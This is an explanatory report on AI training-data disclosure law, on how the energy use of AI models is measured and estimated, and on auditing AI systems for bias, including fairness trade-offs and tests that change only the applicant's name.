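Developers used to disclose more about their training data. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, attributes the decline to competition and the wish to avoid liability.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made the competitive argument in court. It sued to overturn AB 2013, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. In the company's view, even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had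 not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that such a general summary reveals any secret. A company can disclose that it filters its data without describing its method. He concedes to xAI that the public's interest in training data is less obvious than its interest in, say, food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy part of that interest.

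Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that even complete EU summaries of training data would reveal nothing valuable, because all the major developers start from much the same publicly available material. This seems plausible for web pages but less convincing for licensed archives and for examples that a company pays experts to write. Nobody can test the claim while no large developer names the websites it trained on.

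Fear of lawsuits is probably the stronger motive for secrecy. A developer that lists a pirated library or a particular newspaper gives the copyright owners evidence against it. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (2025). The company's caution is understandable, but the food writer wants the list because it could help her sue.

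### The choices behind a list of contents

Will Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that the longer lists of training data that campaigners want would not make developers accountable, because people who know what is in a dataset still don't know why it is there or how to contest it. He agrees that current disclosures are vague, and cites the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found training data among the most opaque aspects of AI systems.

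Orr gives web crawlers as an example. Somebody decides how a crawler discovers new pages and which to collect first, and research on crawlers shows that these decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. A list of the resulting websites would show the imbalance but not the decision that caused it. Orr argues that documentation can also hide choices, because people write it afterwards and turn improvised decisions into a tidy account. Readers then can't see that the decisions could have been different.

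Orr's argument is persuasive for a school that finds a chatbot weak in its pupils' home language. Knowing that 0.1% of the training text was in that language would confirm the problem, but knowing that a quality filter had removed most of the text in that language would suggest a remedy. The argument is much less persuasive for the food writer, who wants to know whether her recipes are in the data and could find out from a searchable list.

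Orr's proposal also conflicts with the strongest argument for trade secrecy. xAI says its secret lies in its judgements about which datasets to use and how to use them, and these are the choices Orr wants developers to explain. If Open Future is right that developers use mostly the same raw material, they differ mainly in those judgements, which a court would find easier to protect than a list of websites. Disclosing the choices to a regulator, as Hattingh suggests, might be a workable compromise, but the food writer would then depend on the regulator to look for her blog.

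## Measuring how much energy a model uses

A school that wants to compare chatbots by energy use can find measurements of open-weight models, but for closed services it has to rely on estimates or whatever the company publishes.

Energy figures are also easy to misread. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) lists two measurements of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, 1.72 and 0.04 watt-hours per query. Both are valid, and they differ 43-fold because the testers ran the model in very different ways.

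### Power, energy and carbon

Power is the rate at which a device uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 50-watt bulb uses 50 watt-hours (Wh) in an hour. A thousand watt-hours make one kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on electricity bills. Researchers often use joules instead; one watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

People convert energy into emissions by multiplying it by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the grams of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases) emitted per kilowatt-hour. Berget AI's *New open-source method shows the same AI request emits 8.5 times more* (2026) gives about 8 grams for Sweden, 337 for Germany and 470 for the world. An emissions estimate for a closed chatbot therefore depends heavily on where its computers are, which users seldom know.

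Berget AI, which rents out AI computing in Sweden, estimates that a typical request to the open-weight model Kimi K3 uses about 4 Wh and causes 0.38 grams of greenhouse gas emissions in Sweden or 3.2 grams in Texas. The Texas figure is hard to reproduce because the company attributes about 2.9 grams to electricity, but 4 Wh would emit only 1.3 grams at its own rate for Texas (333 grams per kWh). In the Swedish estimate, 89% of the emissions come from manufacturing the hardware, which many other calculations leave out.

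### What a figure has to specify

An energy figure can cover training, which happens once, or inference, which happens with every query. Training is easier to define but hard for outsiders to verify. According to Oviedo and colleagues, ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025. They estimate that a typical query uses 0.31 Wh, so inference would use 775,000 kWh a day. That is slightly more than the training figure AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024, though the largest models take far more energy to train.

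The task affects energy use mostly because it determines how long the answer is. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models on seven tasks. Answers in ordinary conversation averaged 717 tokens and 0.05 Wh. Answers to graduate-level science questions, for which the models wrote out their reasoning, averaged 6,988 tokens and 1.28 Wh. A single video clip took much more, from 7 to 322 Wh, depending on the model, resolution and number of frames.

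These figures cover only the graphics chips that do most of the calculation. Chung and colleagues put the chips' share of a data centre's energy at 50% to 70%. If the chips use 0.20 Wh for an answer, the whole data centre uses roughly 0.29 to 0.40 Wh. The rest goes to other computer parts, networking, cooling and power supply. Operators describe the energy used for cooling and power supply with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the building's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. A PUE of 1.2 means the building uses 20% more energy than its computers do.

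The last choice is whether to measure on a test bench or in a live service. A chip draws some power even when much of it is idle. Live services avoid this waste by batching, or calculating answers for many users at once. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut the energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its original level. A test that runs one query at a time does not capture this saving.

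### Measuring open-weight models

AI Energy Score is a public rating scheme that Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) introduced with 166 models and ten tasks, such as summarising text and generating images. The procedure is the same for every model:

1. The testers take 1,000 examples of a task from three existing datasets.
2. They run the model on Nvidia H100 chips, one query at a time, while software records the energy.
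3. They repeat the test ten times and average the energy used by the graphics chips.
4. They publish the watt-hours per 1,000 queries and a label with one to five stars, five being the most efficient.

The stars look like those on a fridge's energy label but are less informative. They only compare a model with others on the same leaderboard, so a model can lose a star when more efficient ones are added. For text generation, the project also awards stars separately in three size classes, so a five-star model in the largest class may use far more energy than a one-star model in the smallest.

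The project's description is also unclear about how it sets the bands. It mentions dividing the range of energy use into five equal parts, but also giving five stars to the 20% of models that use the least energy. These two methods can produce quite different results. If models ranged from 50 to 8,550 Wh, each equal part would be 1,700 Wh wide, so models using 60 and 1,600 Wh would both get five stars under the first method. A school should compare models by watt-hours instead of stars.

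Developers of closed models can run the test themselves, upload the logs and promise that they are accurate. Salesforce, which helped launch the scheme, announced that it would publish figures for its own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published figures that compare their models, according to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026).

The ML.ENERGY Leaderboard, run by researchers at the University of Michigan, tries to imitate a live service. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced version 3.0 on 4 February, and Chung and colleagues describe its method. They run each model with software that real services use, with different batch sizes and numbers of chips. They measure the energy the computer uses while fully busy and divide it by the number of tokens it generates in that time. Readers can compare models at the same response speed, which matters because large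 batches save energy but make each user wait longer.

Chung and colleagues criticise AI Energy Score for running one query at a time, because this overstates the energy that live services use. AI Energy Score does this deliberately, to keep the comparison fair. But the number of queries run together, called the batch size, can also change which model looks better. Chung and colleagues compared models with versions that store their numbers less precisely to save work. The less precise version used more energy in all seven comparisons with batches of 8 to 16, but less in 11 of the 12 with batches of 65 to 256. A ranking from one-at-a-time tests may therefore not hold for a busy service.

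People who run a model themselves can measure its energy use with CodeCarbon, the free software that AI Energy Score uses. A programmer starts the tracker, runs the model, stops the tracker and reads the result. The software gets the graphics chips' energy use from Nvidia's monitoring tool and adds figures for the processor and memory. CodeCarbon is the best choice for a university group that wants to know how much energy it uses running models, but it can't measure a model running on someone else's computers.

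### Estimating closed services

EcoLogits, a tool from the French non-profit GenAI Impact, estimates the energy a model uses from its size, its design and the length of its answer. It also covers carbon emissions and chip manufacturing. For closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, it has to rely on guesses about their size, some based on rumours, which limits the accuracy of its results.

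Some chat tools show users energy figures. ChatUI-Energy, which a Hugging Face engineer released in 2025, gives an estimate for each message in chats with open-weight models. In compar:IA, a French government service, people compare answers from two unnamed models, vote for the better one and see EcoLogits estimates of the energy used. Its *From votes to a leaderboard* ranked 112 models in June 2026 and left the energy column blank for 36 closed models whose size and design are secret. Leaving the column blank is more honest than printing a guess, but it means readers get no energy figure for eight of the ten most popular models.

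The estimates for open models should also be read with care. According to the leaderboard's text, Llama 3 405B uses ten times as much energy as GLM 4.5, a model of similar size, but the table next to it lists 9.1 and 1.9 Wh per 1,000 tokens, a ratio of about five.

The newest estimates for closed models come from CLEER, which the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company, launched on 29 September 2026. It works in four steps:

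1. The researchers measure more than 20 open models in realistic conditions, with different hardware and batch sizes.
2. They match each closed model to the open models whose observed performance is most similar.
3. They use the power measurements of those open models to project the closed model's energy per token.
4. They report a range to reflect the uncertainty.

Google's models run on Google's own chips, and outsiders have no tool to measure how much energy those chips use. For Gemini, CLEER therefore starts from the energy figure that Google published.

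CLEER estimates that the energy used for the same task can vary more than 30-fold depending on the model. On average, the companies' most capable models used nearly four times as much energy as their light ones. Price was an imperfect guide to energy use, since the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy in about one comparison in five.

Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens to process, so its comparisons leave out answer length, one of the main reasons models differ in practice. A model that writes very long answers therefore looks better than it should. The researchers also adjust CLEER to fit the few figures companies have disclosed, so it can't serve as an independent check on those figures.

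| Tool | Who runs it | Measured or estimated | Models covered | Skill needed | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Hugging Face, Salesforce and partners | Measured, one query at a time | Open models, and closed ones that developers submit | None to read the results | December 2025 |
| ML.ENERGY Leaderboard 3.0 | University of Michigan | Measured, in batches | 46 open-weight models | Some technical knowledge | February 2026, with a data toolkit in March |
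| CodeCarbon | Open-source project | Mostly measured | Any model the user runs | Programming | Software, no leaderboard |
| EcoLogits | GenAI Impact | Estimated from size and design | Open and closed | Little to read, programming to build in | Software, no leaderboard |
| ChatUI-Energy | Hugging Face | Estimated for each message | Open-weight models | None | Launched in 2025 |
| compar:IA | French government | Estimated with EcoLogits | 76 of the 112 models listed | None | June 2026 |
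| CLEER | Sustainable AI Group | Estimated from tests of similar open models | Open and closed | None | September 2026 |

### What reasoning costs

In December 2025, AI Energy Score published results for 40 open models, some of them reasoning models. The testers ran every model on the same hardware with the same 1,000 prompts, which ranged from simple questions about sport to harder mathematics.

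Two versions of a press story gave different averages for how much energy reasoning models use. Bloomberg Law's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), dated 4 December, reported that they used 100 times as much as models that lacked reasoning or had it switched off. The next day's version, Metz and Bass's *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (2025), changed the figure to 30. Both describe the same comparison in the same words, so they can't both be right. The later version does not explain the change, but it is presumably a correction, so 30 is the safer figure to quote.

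No single average describes these results well. Metz and Bass give figures for three of the models, in watt-hours per 1,000 prompts:

| Model | Reasoning off or low | Reasoning on or high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller version of DeepSeek R1 | 50 (off) | 7,626 | 153 |
| Microsoft Phi 4 reasoning model | 18 (off) | 9,462 | 526 |
| OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model | 5,313 (low) | 8,504 | 1.6 |

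The average of the three ratios is 227, but the three models' combined energy use was only 4.8 times as high with more reasoning. Both figures are correct, but the first gives each model equal weight, while the second gives most weight to gpt-oss, which used a lot of energy even on its low setting. Anyone who quotes an average should therefore explain how it was calculated, and a school is better off looking up the figure for the model it plans to use.

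Chung and colleagues found a similar average, 25 times the energy, but their reasoning models answered hard science questions while the others held ordinary conversations. Most of the gap came from the reasoning models' answers being ten times as long. Long answers also take up more of a chip's memory, so the chip can handle fewer users at once and uses more energy per token. With Qwen 3 32B, answers were 11 times as long and each token took 2.1 times the energy, so each answer took about 23 times as much.

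### Figures for large services

Oviedo and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, estimated what a query costs in a large and busy data centre. They did not measure it. Their calculation for one query is essentially:

$$\text{energy in Wh}=\frac{\text{power in watts}\times\text{tokens in the answer}}{3600\times\text{tokens per second}}\times\text{PUE}$$

The energy needed for an answer depends heavily on how busy the computer is. Suppose a computer with eight H100 chips draws 7,140 watts and generates 2,300 tokens per second across all its users, in a building with a PUE of 1.2. A 300-token answer then uses 7,140 × 300 / (3,600 × 2,300) × 1.2, or 0.31 Wh. If the same computer generated only 230 tokens per second, for instance because few people were using it, the answer would use 3.1 Wh.

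The researchers repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE, taking the speeds from published tests of open models. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For long reasoning answers, which had a median length of 5,000 tokens, the median energy use was 3.91 Wh. They think this figure is probably too low, because they assumed that a model does not slow down as its answer gets very long.

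They conclude that widely quoted public energy figures are 4 to 20 times too high. Examples include a 2023 estimate of 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT query and AI Energy Score's figure of 1.72 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B. They reduce the Llama figure to 1.01 Wh to allow for more efficient number storage, then compare it with their own figure of 0.09 Wh.

The criticism is fair when someone multiplies a result measured one request at a time by a billion users, but AI Energy Score was built to compare models, not to estimate ChatGPT's energy use. The Microsoft figure has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that computers are nearly always busy. It is also based on models with at most 671 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and Berget AI's figure for a typical request to it with a 5,000-token prompt is 4 Wh, 13 times the Microsoft figure.

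The companies have disclosed very little. Laurent (2026), in *Every AI Answer Has a Physical Cost. How Large Is It Really?*, reports Google's estimate that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. Google measured this across its own computers and included idle machines, which makes it the most complete of these figures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He did not say how OpenAI arrived at this number or whether it was measured. Neither company disclosed how long the answers were or which models produced them, and both figures are more than a year old.

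### Why the figures do not fit in one table

Ranking these numbers, which run from 0.04 to 4 Wh, would show little about which models are efficient. AI Energy Score and ML.ENERGY count only the energy used by graphics chips, while Google and Microsoft's researchers also count the energy used by the building. Berget AI's figure is for a request with a far longer prompt. Google gives a median and Altman gives an average, which a few very long answers can raise considerably.

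Energy estimates can differ widely even when they are converted to the same unit. Oviedo and colleagues cite an ML.ENERGY measurement for Llama 3.1 405B equivalent to 0.57 Wh per 1,000 tokens. The compar:IA estimate for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model is 9.1 Wh, 16 times as much. Including the energy used by the rest of the data centre would explain a factor of two at most. The remaining difference must come from different assumptions about how the model runs, which users can't identify from the final number alone.

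The organizations that publish these figures also have interests in them. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft sell AI services and benefit from low numbers. Berget AI benefits from showing that location matters, and the Sustainable AI Group sells advice on measuring emissions. Hugging Face hosts open models, the only models its scheme can test without a developer's help. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, but the ML.ENERGY and AI Energy Score results are easier to trust than Google's and OpenAI's figures because only the first two come from tests that outsiders can repeat.

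### One person's use over a year

Twenty chatbot queries a day add up to 7,300 a year. For scale, Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, puts a German household's yearly electricity use at 3,000 to 3,500 kWh.

| Energy per query | Per day | Per year | Share of the household's electricity | Emissions at the world average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 Wh | 6.2 Wh | 2.3 kWh | 0.07% | 1.1 kg |
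| 3.1 Wh | 62 Wh | 22.6 kWh | 0.7% | 10.6 kg |

The second row might describe someone who uses a reasoning model for everything. Even then, the chatbot accounts for less than one per cent of the household's electricity.

The first row is probably too low even on Microsoft's assumptions, because a median is the wrong figure for calculating a total. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each, including long answers and spare computers. At that rate, 20 queries a day use 5.3 kWh a year.

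Small amounts of energy per query add up for a data centre. If one query in ten were a long reasoning query, the energy for a billion queries a day would more than double, to about 1.7 gigawatt-hours. AI agents, which carry out many steps for a single request, could raise the total further. CLEER estimates that a typical session with an agent takes 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model. People who want to use less energy will therefore save more by turning off reasoning for simple questions and avoiding needless agent sessions and videos than by sending slightly fewer short messages.

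### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record each model's "known or estimated energy consumption" in its technical documentation. They must share this documentation with the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing power the model used. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are powerful enough for the Act to class them as a systemic risk.

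The documentation may not contain what a chatbot user would want to know. On the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice, model providers report the energy used in training, but only the amount of computation used for inference. Companies that build products on a model have a right to separate documentation, which need not mention energy. The public summaries of training data that the EU and California require do not cover energy use either.

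Another EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their yearly energy use to a European database. These reports cover whole buildings, so they can't show how much electricity a particular model used.

A school can use its contract to ask for more energy information than the law requires suppliers to provide. AI Energy Score provides sample wording for requesting a score or, if there is none, the energy used for typical workloads in kilowatt-hours, along with any independent checks. To make the suppliers' figures comparable, the school should give them all the same few dozen prompts and ask for the energy used across the whole data centre, the length of the model's answers and the reasoning setting.

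## Testing a system for bias

Someone has to compare many decisions to find out whether a lender approves people from one district twice as often as people from another. A bias audit makes this kind of comparison. In *Opening AI's black box*, Scheffler (2026) quotes the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, who describes AI audits as systematic probing from outside. Auditors measure a system's outputs to infer how it works and what effects it has, so they don't have to rely on explanations, which can hide a biased rule.

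An auditor has to choose an outcome and the groups to compare, obtain the system's decisions, choose a measure, allow for chance and interpret the result. A different choice at any of these steps can change the conclusion.

### Choosing the outcome and the groups

An auditor compares an outcome, such as loan approvals or invitations to interview, between groups. The auditor also has to check what the system predicts, because it may accurately predict the wrong thing.

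*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and the health systems treated high costs as a sign of great need. But they had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost. A 2019 study in *Science* calculated that a more accurate measure of need would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

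Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $9,000 next year and the other $6,000, because she lives far from a clinic. A perfect model of costs predicts these figures, so an auditor who compares predicted with actual costs finds no error. The auditor would see the bias only by comparing the predictions with how ill the patients are. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want audits to record who chose a system's objective and which proxies stand in for it. This seems right, although every measure of need has gaps. Counting diagnoses, for instance, misses people who never see a doctor.

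The choice of groups to compare can also hide bias. A company might treat women and men equally well overall, and Black and white applicants equally well, but still treat Black women badly. Auditors should therefore compare combinations of groups when there are enough people in each combination.

### Real decisions or invented cases

Records of an organisation's past decisions show what happened to real people, but outsiders seldom have access to these records. An auditor can instead test the system with invented applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the name. Anyone who can use a chatbot can run this kind of test.

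Testing a model with invented cases that differ in one detail can give the opposite result to comparing its past decisions across groups, without either being wrong. If a lender's model ignores names but penalises short tenancies, changing the name on an invented application makes no difference. The model may still refuse far more people from a group that moves house often. Past decisions would show this disparity because they reflect the other differences between groups, including how long people stay in one home.

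### One set of loans and several verdicts

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and an auditor somehow knows who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Approved | 50 | 20 |
| Approved, would repay | 40 | 16 |
| Approved, would default | 10 | 4 |
| Refused, would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Refused, would default | 40 | 76 |

The auditor can calculate at least four measures of fairness from these figures.

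| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reliability: share of approved applicants who would repay | 80% | 80% |
| Share of good payers whom the lender approves | 80% | 80% |
| Share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves | 20% | 5% |

The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group, so for group B it is 20 / 50, or 0.40. As a rule of thumb in hiring, American agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and group B's ratio is half that.

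The lender can reply, also correctly, that approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups, and that applicants who would repay are equally likely to be approved in either group. Someone in group B who would default could object, again correctly, that applicants in group A who would default get loans four times as often, though it is debatable whether a loan he can't repay would help him.

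### Why software can't choose the measure

The fourfold gap in the last row is unavoidable once the lender has made the two middle rows equal. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *v* the reliability of approvals and *t* the share of good payers whom the lender approves. Then:

$$\text{share of defaulters approved}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

In this example, *v* and *t* are 0.8 for both groups, but *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the result is 0.20 for A and 0.05 for B. The three measures can all be equal only if the groups repay equally often, the lender's approvals are never wrong, or the lender approves no good payers.

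*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a similar result for scores, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a closely related one around the same time. The 2016 proof starts from three reasonable requirements. A score of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of repaying in either group. The average score of people who repay should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who default.

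The loan example is enough to follow the proof. Call the good payers' average score *y* and the defaulters' average *x*. If scores match real chances, the scores in each group must add up to the number of people who repay:

$$50y+50x=50\qquad\text{and}\qquad 20y+80x=20$$

The equation for group A gives *y* = 1 − *x*. Substituting this into the equation for group B leaves 60*x* = 0, so *x* is 0 and *y* is 1. The lender would have to give every good payer a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0, which requires perfect prediction.

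The proof does not show which demand to give up. That depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does and partly on why the groups differ. If a default ruins the borrower, approving more people who will default harms them. If group B repays less often because lenders have long charged it higher interest, a system whose approvals are equally reliable for both groups would carry that disadvantage forward.

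Meeting one standard can also worsen the results on others. To raise the impact ratio to 0.8, the lender could approve 40 people in group B, but at least 20 of them would default. It could instead approve only 25 people in group A. With the same reliability, 20 of these would repay, so the lender would approve only 40% of group A's good payers, compared with 80% of group B's. The lender can use software to calculate these consequences, but people have to decide which are acceptable.

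In practice the lender's data is also incomplete, because it learns who repays only among the people it approves. Its records give only the first two measures, so it has to estimate the other two.

### Changing only the name

A consumer organisation that wants to know whether a chatbot treats people differently by name could proceed as follows:

1. Write 200 realistic cases, for instance CVs with the question whether to invite the applicant to an interview.
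2. Make two copies of each case that differ only in the name.
3. Enter each copy in a new chat, with memory switched off.
4. Record which answers are favourable, using a rule written down beforehand.

Suppose the chatbot gives a favourable answer for 60% of the cases with the first name (120 of 200) and 52% with the second (104 of 200). The gap is 8 percentage points. Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples, the 95% interval is:

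$$0.08\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{200}+\frac{0.52\times0.48}{200}}=0.08\pm0.097$$

The confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +18 points, so the gap may be due to chance. But the data are consistent with a large advantage for the first name, so the organisation shouldn't announce that the chatbot is fair. With about 300 cases per name, the same percentages would give an interval that just excludes zero.

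This calculation ignores the fact that each case appears under both names. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which concerns hiring software, cites a standard method for such pairs that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It looks only at cases in which the two answers differ. The same 60% and 52% could come from either of these sets of results:

| Answers to the same case | Mostly stable chatbot | Erratic chatbot |
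|---|---|---|
| Favourable for both names | 100 | 64 |
| Favourable for the first name only | 20 | 56 |
| Favourable for the second name only | 4 | 40 |
| Unfavourable for both | 76 | 40 |
| 95% interval for the gap, in points | +3 to +13 | −2 to +18 |

With the stable chatbot, 20 of the 24 differences favour the first name, which would rarely happen by chance. With the erratic one, the differences go both ways, and many may come from randomness in how a chatbot picks its words. The organisation should therefore keep the pairs together in its records. It should also enter some cases twice with the same name, to see how often the answer changes anyway.

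Researchers can mistake random variation in a model's answers for bias. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge invented job applicants, borrowers and patients whose names suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. In an early draft, they compared the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups with the gap between two runs of the same case. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average further apart than two random numbers, by a factor of 2.25 if the numbers follow a bell curve, and this accounted for most of the apparent bias.

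After correcting the mistake, Morla and colleagues still found a small effect in hiring, with white men's names scoring lowest. Three of their four models came from one company, so they don't present this as a general finding. They cite another study in which Black women's names got the least advantageous advice, and a study of about 361,000 CVs in which the direction of the gaps varied. A school or employer therefore can't assume that a result for one model and task applies to another.

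### What a gap can mean

A name can suggest social class as well as race or gender. When Morla and colleagues checked the impressions given by the names in their test, perceived class closely followed perceived race, so a gap in results between groups could be a response to either. Using many names for each group at least prevents one unusual name from determining the result.

A test can also be too simple, so finding no bias with two-line CVs is weak evidence about real ones. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who found that telling a model not to discriminate reduced hiring gaps in simple test cases but not in cases with realistic detail.

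Anyone who runs enough tests will also find some gaps by chance. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for bias in everyday choices in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders or political views, 20 per group, and choose between two reasonable actions, such as booking childcare online or by text message. They tried 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group. If a combination showed no statistically significant gap, they could generate a new scenario for it up to three times. They ended up with 506 cases of bias.

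Running a test with a 5% false-alarm rate four times would produce a false alarm for at most about 19% of the combinations, or roughly 150. Most of the 506 cases therefore probably reflect real patterns in the model. In a re-run of 306 of them on two other models, the groups came out in the same order more than 90% of the time. But the researchers were looking for gaps, so the total doesn't show how common bias is. The model was also playing characters with a stated identity, and it might behave differently towards a user whose identity it has to infer.

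### Tools for measuring bias

None of the available tools carries out a whole audit. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn are programming libraries that calculate many fairness measures from a table of decisions. They could produce all four measures for the loan example, but they don't show which one should count. Aequitas compares gaps with a threshold that the user sets. Google's What-If Tool lets people explore how changes to the data or the approval threshold would affect the outcomes (Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Bias Detection*).

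All four require data on who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't record race or religion. The bias detection tool from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, instead searches the data for clusters of people with unusual results. Someone then has to work out what the people in a cluster have in common and whether it matters.

Digital Journal's *A new Vector tool screens AI training data for bias* (2026) introduces UnBias-Plus, which the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, released in July. The tool flags biased language in text, including training data, but it can't detect a gap like the one in the loan example, since the lender's model might never process a biased sentence.

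Other tools are for ordinary users. *Vipera* (2025) helps people audit image generators by charting what the pictures contain and suggesting what to check next. A user could see, for example, how many of 100 generated images of doctors show women. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems* describes WeAudit, where people compare AI-generated output and report harms they notice. *MonitrLLM* (2026) lets a community collect its members' real conversations with chatbots, along with what they wanted and whether they got it. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) mentions PHAWM, a project that provides audit workbenches for people without AI expertise.

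| Tool | Who runs it | Input needed | Skill needed | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Open-source project started by IBM | Decisions and groups, plus real outcomes for some measures | Programming | April 2024 |
| Fairlearn | Open-source project | The same | Programming | June 2026 |
| Aequitas | University researchers | The same | Some technical knowledge | Launched in 2018, current state unconfirmed |
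| What-If Tool | Google | A model and sample data | Some technical knowledge | Launched in 2018, current state unconfirmed |
| Bias detection tool | Algorithm Audit | Decisions, without group labels | Little | Unconfirmed |
| UnBias-Plus | Vector Institute | Text | Unconfirmed | July 2026 |
| Vipera | University researchers | Prompts for an image generator | Little | October 2025 |
| WeAudit | Carnegie Mellon University | Prompts and users' reports | None | Unconfirmed |
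| IndieLabel | Stanford researchers | Ratings of a few online comments | None | Launched in 2022, current state unconfirmed |
| MonitrLLM | Researchers, with communities | Members' conversations | None | August 2026 |

Of the two programming libraries, Fairlearn is the safer choice because it has been updated more recently than AI Fairness 360. The software index page piwheels' *fairlearn* dates version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already covers 0.15.0. AI Fairness 360 joined an open-source foundation in 2020 (LF AI, 2020), but the latest version listed on piwheels' *aif360*, 0.6.1, dates from April 2024. Ecosyste.ms' *AI Fairness 360 (AIF360)* shows 210 unresolved issues and no change to the code for over a year. People can probably still use AI Fairness 360, but they may have trouble running it with newer software.

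Before planning an audit around a tool for decision data, a group can test the tool on the loan example. A working tool should report approval rates of 50% and 20%.

### What lay auditors noticed

Users come across problems in daily life that experts didn't think to test for. Twitter users, for example, noticed that the site's automatic picture cropping seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. They tried more pictures and challenged each other's evidence. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) named this practice and traced how it develops, from one person's suspicion to shared testing and, ideally, a remedy.

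*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest comparison with experts. In the study, 17 people without technical training audited a popular model that scores how toxic online comments are. Each participant rated a small number of comments, since nobody can read thousands in one sitting. A tool called IndieLabel then predicted how that person would rate the rest and pointed out topics on which the model's scores differed from theirs.

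The participants found problems that formal audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention. The model missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma, and it flagged slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Recognising either error requires knowing how a community talks. IndieLabel can mispredict a person's views, so users still need to read the comments behind a suspected pattern.

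In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) had 23 people look for harmful behaviour in the systems they used. Over two weeks of keeping diaries, they submitted 160 reports with evidence, on subjects including age, body type, disability and religion. Their own experience of prejudice strongly guided where they looked. This helps explain what they found, but it also means a crowd misses whatever its members haven't experienced. No volunteer described themselves as very conservative, and the researchers recruited half as many men as women. The reports are also only leads, since a few odd search results don't establish a pattern.

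Lay people are less reliable at deciding which biases matter most. Alexander and colleagues showed 500 American adults pairs of cases from their atlas and asked which case in each pair deserved review first. People who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance, although the 8,010 choices together favoured some cases over others. People prioritised high-stakes decisions and cases in which every character in a group chose the same option. The size of the gap between groups affected their choices only for political views.

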